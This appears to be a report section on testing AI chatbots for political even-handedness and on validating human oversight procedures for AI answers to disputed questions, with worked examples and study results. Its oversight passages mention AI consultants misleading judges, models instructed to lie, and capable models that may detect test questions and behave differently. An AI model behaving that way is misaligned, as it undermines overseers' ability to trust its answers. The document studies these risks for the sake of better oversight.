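In November 2025, Anthropic published a larger test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough, equally willing to engage and equally well supported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself on 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic made both the test and the main grader, but it got broadly similar results with other graders, including GPT-5. That makes simple favouritism less likely, though the graders could still agree because they share the same errors.

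An invented pair shows how the grading works:

- Write a short argument that the federal minimum wage should rise.
- Write a short argument that the federal minimum wage should not rise.

Suppose a model answers the first request with 200 words and two studies, and the second with 80 words, one study and a warning that many economists disagree. A grader should fail this pair because the model made a better case for one side and warned readers only about the other. The pair passes if the model writes 150 words for each side, cites two studies for each and adds the same warning to both.

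A grader can apply the test without knowing whether the minimum wage should rise, which makes it attractive for unsettled questions. But a model can also pass by giving two equally bad answers, such as inventing two studies for each side or refusing both requests. Anthropic measured refusals separately for this reason, along with how often a model acknowledged opposing views.

An AI can be even-handed and still flatter users, as ChatGPT did when it flattered both sides on voter ID laws. Forum AI seems right to have given those answers a failing grade, since people on both sides would come away more certain of their views without having learned why others disagree.

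OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, relies less on symmetry. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with the wording of each topic's prompts ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader compared each answer with a description of objective behaviour and looked for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- dismissing the user's view
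- amplifying the user's political language
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It measured bias against its own description of objective behaviour, so accepting the result means accepting the company's judgment of what objectivity requires.

### When the evidence favours one side

Even-handedness conflicts with accuracy when one side is right about the facts. If one person asks a chatbot why global warming is mostly human-caused, and another asks why it is mostly natural, equally confident explanations would mislead the second person. A good answer to the second question would include the fact that nearly all climate scientists think warming is mostly human-caused.

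Suppose a tester writes 100 pairs of prompts, and the evidence clearly favours one side in 20 of them. An accurate model would treat the two sides differently in those 20 pairs. If the grader counts every difference as bias, the accurate model scores 80%, while a model that presents every dispute as evenly balanced scores 100%. A company that trained its models to do well on this test would teach them to hide what the evidence shows.

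Defenders of paired prompts can reasonably answer that a model should apply the same standards to both sides but needn't reach the same conclusion about both. Testers can also leave out questions that experts have settled, or ask only for arguments that the reader knows to be one-sided. It is fair to expect a model to put equal effort into openly persuasive essays for either side.

Somebody must decide which disputes are one-sided, and that decision can be as controversial as the dispute itself. Some Americans who attribute warming to natural causes, for example, would consider it biased to leave the question out.

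Testers can partly avoid this by changing the evidence instead of the request. They could invent two studies of a voting law that are identical except that one finds the law costs Democrats votes and the other finds it costs Republicans the same number. Because the evidence on the two sides is equal by design, a model that calls one study convincing and the other weak is probably biased, whatever the truth about real voting laws. A model could still pass this test and describe real studies unfairly.

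### What US agencies may buy

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, made even-handedness a condition of selling language models to US federal agencies. It directed agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into their answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

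The order told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to charge a vendor the cost of removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the rules. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and descriptions of the model, and to give users a way to report bad answers. Hewitt and colleagues cite the order, together with the European Union's ban on harmful manipulation by AI, as evidence that a chatbot's influence on opinion now carries legal risk for its developer.

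Critics can fairly question the order's own neutrality, since its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. Supporters can reply that the principle's wording covers partisan judgments of any kind. The order sets no specific test or pass mark, so a lot depends on who judges compliance.

The order also doesn't rank its two principles. A model that attributes global warming mostly to human activity follows the first, but an official who considers that claim partisan could object under the second. The agency would have to decide whether the question is settled before deciding whether the model was neutral.

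## Designing and validating oversight of AI answers

An organisation that has to accept or reject AI answers on disputed questions can borrow from all of these attempts. Seven steps look worth combining, although nobody has tested them together. In the table, "experiment" means that researchers tested something close to the step on judgments they could score. "Analogy" means that the step seemed to help in a different setting, such as disputes between scientists. "Argument" means that there is a reason to expect the step to help, but nobody has tested it.

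| Step | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record each reviewer's view at the start | Argument | Prior beliefs affect verdicts, but nobody has shown that writing them down helps |
| Obtain the best case for each side | Experiment | People judged Covid-19 claims better after a debate than after hearing one assigned side |
| Agree on what would count as evidence | Analogy | Rival scientists found flaws in each other's tests this way |
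| List cruxes | Analogy | Forecasters found cruxes about AI risk, though each explained little of their disagreement |
| Collect private probabilities before any discussion | Experiment, mixed | Discussion made lay readers of a debate more confident but no more accurate, though it helped medical students |
| Correct the probabilities and average them | Experiment | This cut British analysts' average error by 61%, partly by pulling extreme numbers towards the middle |
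| Report remaining disagreement | Analogy | Panels of AI judges lost accuracy when they had to reach consensus |

Recording a reviewer's starting view takes a minute, and without it nobody can tell whether the verdict came from the arguments or from the reviewer's existing opinion. Recording it could backfire, though, because people may feel committed to a view they have written down. Reviewers can still confer after giving their private probabilities, as long as the organisation keeps the numbers from both before and after the discussion.

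### One question, step by step

Suppose a state has adopted a photo ID law. An AI system says there is an 85% chance that the law lowered turnout at the next election by at least one percentage point. (All facts and numbers in this example are invented.) A company recruits four reviewers, two who lean towards this claim and two who lean against it. The company decides beforehand to reject any answer whose probability is outside the range of the reviewers' final probabilities.

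The reviewers write down their starting views, then read two AI systems' best cases, one for each side. One system points out that turnout fell two percentage points more in counties where many people lacked ID. The other replies that many of those counties had also closed polling stations.

The reviewers agree that a comparison of counties that closed no polling stations would be good evidence. They also agree that a difference of at least one point would count for the claim and a smaller one against it. In three months the state will publish the records they need, so this comparison gives them a crux.

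Each reviewer then privately gives probabilities for three outcomes, only one of which can be true.

| Reviewer | Starting view | Fell by at least 1 point | Fell by less | Did not fall | Total | Corrected probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 25% | 20% | 115% | 65% |
| B | 65% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 40% | 45% | 30% | 115% | 35% |
| D | 10% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 130% | 20% |

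The correction is called coherentization. For example, it takes 5 points off each of reviewer A's three numbers. The corrected probabilities of the claim average 45%.

The company rejects the answer because the AI system's 85% is above even reviewer A's number, and an answer given with that much confidence should have persuaded at least one reviewer. The claim may still be true, and the AI system may have information the reviewers lack.

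The company then asks each pair of reviewers for joint estimates about the crux.

| Pair | Chance that the difference is at least 1 point | Probability of the claim if it is | Probability of the claim if it isn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75% | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |
| C and D | 25% | 65% | 15% | 27.5% |

The pairs are 35 points apart now but expect to be only 10 points apart once the records are out, whatever they show. Most of their disagreement is therefore about something the company can look up in three months. Until then, it can report the 45% average, the range from 20% to 65%, and the reason for the spread. The company should consider separately whether preventing fraud would justify such a fall.

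### The argument from proxy questions

Reviewers could follow all seven steps and still reject good answers. The obvious test is to try the procedure on proxy questions, whose answers the tester knows and the reviewers don't. The argument for relying on such a test goes like this:

1. On proxy questions, reviewers who use the procedure judge more accurately than reviewers who don't.
2. The answer key is right, and the reviewers can't remember the answers or look them up.
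3. The AI systems argue as well and as honestly on proxy questions as on unsettled ones.
4. Errors have the same causes on both kinds of question, so whatever prevents them on one kind prevents them on the other.
5. Therefore, reviewers who use the procedure also judge unsettled questions more accurately.

An experiment can establish the first premise, and a careful tester can make the second one true. The third is less certain, because a capable model may detect test questions and behave differently on them.

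The premise about the causes of errors is the weakest. Questions often become settled because somebody finds very good evidence, so a proxy question tends to come with a decisive fact that one side can cite. A procedure may do well on proxies simply because it reveals that fact. An unsettled question may have no such fact. Reviewers then make mistakes in weighing many weak clues or in choosing which studies to trust, and a procedure that is good at finding decisive facts may not help with either.

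An oversight method that works on one set of questions can fail on another, even when both sets have known answers. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer questions while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged its answers and decided whether to accept them. The table shows how often Haiku accepted an answer that Sonnet had not changed.

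| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions) | 67% | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (513 harder questions) | 25% | 32% |

Anyone who had used the science questions as proxies for the harder exam would have adopted a procedure that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones on that exam. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did distinguish them to some extent on the same exam, accepting 74% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

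Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tested a procedure on proxies and then applied it to questions with no known answers. They collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Most are unsolved rather than disputed, but in both cases a tester has no known answer to check against. The researchers built an automatic checker from OpenAI's o3 and first tried it on exam questions, where about 31% of the answers it passed were right. On the unsolved questions, it passed at least one answer to 144 of the 500. People checked 91 of those 144 and found a right answer to only 10, or 11%.

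The fall from 31% to 11% in the share of accepted answers that were right may not mean that the argument from proxies fails. The exam results imply that the checker accepted about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, and that 13% of all the answers were right. If only 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were right, the same checker would produce the 11% without being any less reliable. The people checking also found it easier to prove answers wrong than right, which biased their sample towards wrong ones. Testers should report how often a procedure accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, because the share of accepted answers that are right depends too much on how many were right to begin with.

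One of the checker's failures does count against the premise about causes. Many wrong answers to the unsolved questions cited nonexistent references, and the checker missed this, probably because it couldn't browse the web. Exam questions with short answers would rarely have revealed that weakness.

### Better proxies

Testers could strengthen the argument by grading proxy questions by how closely they resemble the unsettled ones. People who don't know the results could rate each proxy on how much experts disagreed about it, how indirect the evidence was, and how strongly people felt. If a procedure added 12 points of accuracy on textbook facts, 8 on specialist questions and 3 on recent disputes, it would be optimistic to expect a large gain on questions that are still open. Gains of 9, 10 and 9 would make it much more believable that the improvement carries over to open questions.

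Disputes that were later resolved are probably the best proxies for unsettled questions, provided reviewers see only the evidence available before the resolution. But if a model was trained after a dispute was resolved, its training data may include the outcome. It is safer to collect judgments on open disputes and score them once the disputes are resolved. Even then, the disputes that get resolved are likely to be the easier ones.

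Researchers who pool experts' estimates have used similar proxies for years, which they call seed questions. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal seed question is one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later. In *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, researchers scored experts on such questions and used the scores to weight their answers to questions that existing data couldn't settle.

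The evidence for this weighting has the same gap as the argument from proxies. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, written by researchers who use the method, cites an analysis of 62 expert studies. The analysts calculated weights from some of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Because the test questions also had known answers, the analysis can't show that the weights work on questions without answers. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* adds that the gains have been demonstrated for estimates of quantities, not for the probabilities of events.

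Weighting can also give a few people nearly all the influence. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions and estimated how likely patients were to die within 30 days. Two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. This lowered the pooled estimate for every case, shifting the range across cases from 21–63% to 12–51%. A plain average seems safer unless the company has many good proxies.

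### How large the test must be

Suppose reviewers are right 60% of the time without the procedure, and a company wants to know whether the procedure raises this to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of judgments needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

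Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The two terms in square brackets are 1.322 and 0.565, which add to 1.887. Squaring this and dividing by 0.01 gives about 356 judgments per group, or 712 in all. Detecting a rise to only 65% would take about 1,470 per group.

These numbers are correct only if the judgments are independent. If each reviewer makes ten judgments and the correlation between them is 0.1, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 680 per group from 68 reviewers. By this standard, many of the experiments on debate were too small to detect a ten-point difference reliably.

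### When accuracy is the wrong measure

A reviewer who believes everything an AI system says will be right 90% of the time if the system is. That is an excellent score for somebody who provides no oversight at all. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore propose to measure how much better an AI system does by telling the truth. Their agent score difference is:

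agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

The tester runs the procedure twice. In one run, the AI system argues for the true answer, and p_true is the probability the judge then gives that answer. In the other, it argues for the false answer, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false one. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is log(0.8) − log(0.6) = 0.29. If the judge believes whatever the AI system argues, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so the AI system gains nothing by being honest.

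Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The version of the score they reported is based on the Brier score and, by their formula, equals twice the gap between p_true and p_false.

| Procedure | Reported score | Gap between the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
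| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

The judge did far worse with a consultant than alone, apparently because asking questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead it. Debate's win over consultancy is therefore weak evidence for debate, which beat the unaided judge by only 6 to 9 points. The experiment was also a small demonstration, using models that researchers had told to lie. Models that lie for their own reasons might be better at it.

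Nobody can calculate this score for an unsettled question, since it requires knowing which answer is true. But a tester can run the procedure once for each side. Suppose the judge gives "yes" an 80% probability after the AI system argues for yes, and gives "no" a 75% probability after it argues for no. If the side the system argued made no difference, the two numbers would add up to 100%. Here they total 155%, so the verdict depends heavily on which side the system argued.

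### Tests that need no answer

Several other tests can expose a bad procedure without an answer to the main question.

| Test | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels or order of the two sides | Verdicts that depend on who is arguing or who goes first | A fixed opinion that ignores the arguments |
| Plant known errors | Reviewers who overlook errors of that type | Types of error that nobody thought to plant |
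| Repeat with a fresh panel | Verdicts that depend on who is on the panel | Mistakes that both panels share |
| Score cruxes as they resolve | Poor forecasts of near-term facts | Wrong beliefs about what those facts imply |

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) combined planted errors with swapped order. The researchers took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and made copies that each contained one new flaw, such as a comparison that unfairly favored one method. The edits typically changed about 2% of the text. The researchers removed pairs that some models found easy, then had AI models choose the sounder design from each of the remaining 1,858 pairs.

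Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. This implies that its answer changed with the order on about 46% of pairs and was wrong in both orders on about 11%. A swap test would reveal the inconsistent answers but not the consistently wrong ones. The newer Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs.

The models often identified the planted flaw but excused it because the design was specific, openly described or common practice. A tester who only checked whether a reviewer mentioned the flaw would count these mistakes as successes. Models also did worse when they scored each design separately, which is closer to how an overseer judges a single answer. Opus 5 scored the original higher in only 68.8% of pairs (counting ties as half).

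Planted errors also need checking. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, based on a sample examined by graduate-level reviewers. In most of the rejected cases, reviewers agreed that the method had changed but not that it had clearly become worse, so an overseer scored as missing the error may be right.

A tester who uses fresh panels has to know how much disagreement to expect by chance. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the averages of two five-person panels has a standard deviation of about 13 points (20 × √(2/5)), so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The second panel also has to differ enough from the first to provide new information. Nie and colleagues found that OpenAI's models overrated each other's answers, so replacing one of them with another would not make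 a fresh panel.

Cruxes are the only one of these tests scored against real outcomes. If the turnout difference in the example is at least one point, reviewers A and B get a Brier score of 0.06 for their 75% forecast, and C and D get 0.56. One crux is weak evidence about anybody's judgment, so the company would need dozens. The company can also check whether C and D raise their probability to 65%, as they said they would. Peer prediction could provide scores in the meantime, but it would reward both pairs for any mistake they share.

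### Questioning a single AI system

Many organisations will have one AI system and one reviewer, with no opponent to point out errors. Zhang and colleagues work out when such a reviewer can rely on a series of small checks. In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, then repeatedly checks a random one against the records and rejects the schedule if any check fails.

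If there are J requirements and at least one is broken, a requirement drawn at random is broken with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the AI system is. The organiser can also make mistakes when checking. If the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability c, a bad schedule passes one check with probability at most 1 − c/J, and passes n checks with probability at most (1 − c/J)ⁿ.

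With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, bringing this below 5% takes 332 checks, far more than an organiser with time for 20 can do. More checks also raise the chance of wrongly failing a sound schedule. Random checks work better when errors are common or each check covers more of the claim.

The reviewers of the turnout claim could use the same idea. Suppose the AI system's case rests on 30 county figures, three of them invented. A reviewer who picks 10 different figures at random and checks them against official records has a 72% chance of catching at least one invented figure. Checking 19 raises this to 96%. Such checks would also have caught many of the invented references in the answers to the Stack Exchange questions.

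Factual checks can't settle the main question, since a bad argument can still cite 30 accurate figures. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their guarantees because their method requires a claim that is definitely true or false and checks with a known chance of exposing an error. The method is therefore best suited to cruxes and to the factual claims inside an answer.

### Review teams with and without AI

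People who review AI answers will often use AI themselves, which may not make them better reviewers. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further checks. Human-only teams used no AI, and AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were told not to read the paper, code or data themselves.

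| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI assistance made no clear difference to whether a team reproduced the results, but the assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams (p = 0.006 after adjustment for differences between teams). The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. A manager who tracked only whether teams reproduced the results would have concluded that the AI did no harm.

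Human-only teams also did poorly. On average, teams missed about 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. Assisted teams did only about 4 percentage points worse than human-only teams on this measure, a difference that could also be due to chance. The evidence that AI assistance hurt performance is therefore less clear than the count of major errors suggests.

The teams used the ChatGPT models of 2024, which are far weaker than current ones, so the ranking could well be different today, but the design is still worth copying. The seven-step procedure relies on AI systems to write the case for each side, so a trial of it should include a group of reviewers who research both sides themselves.
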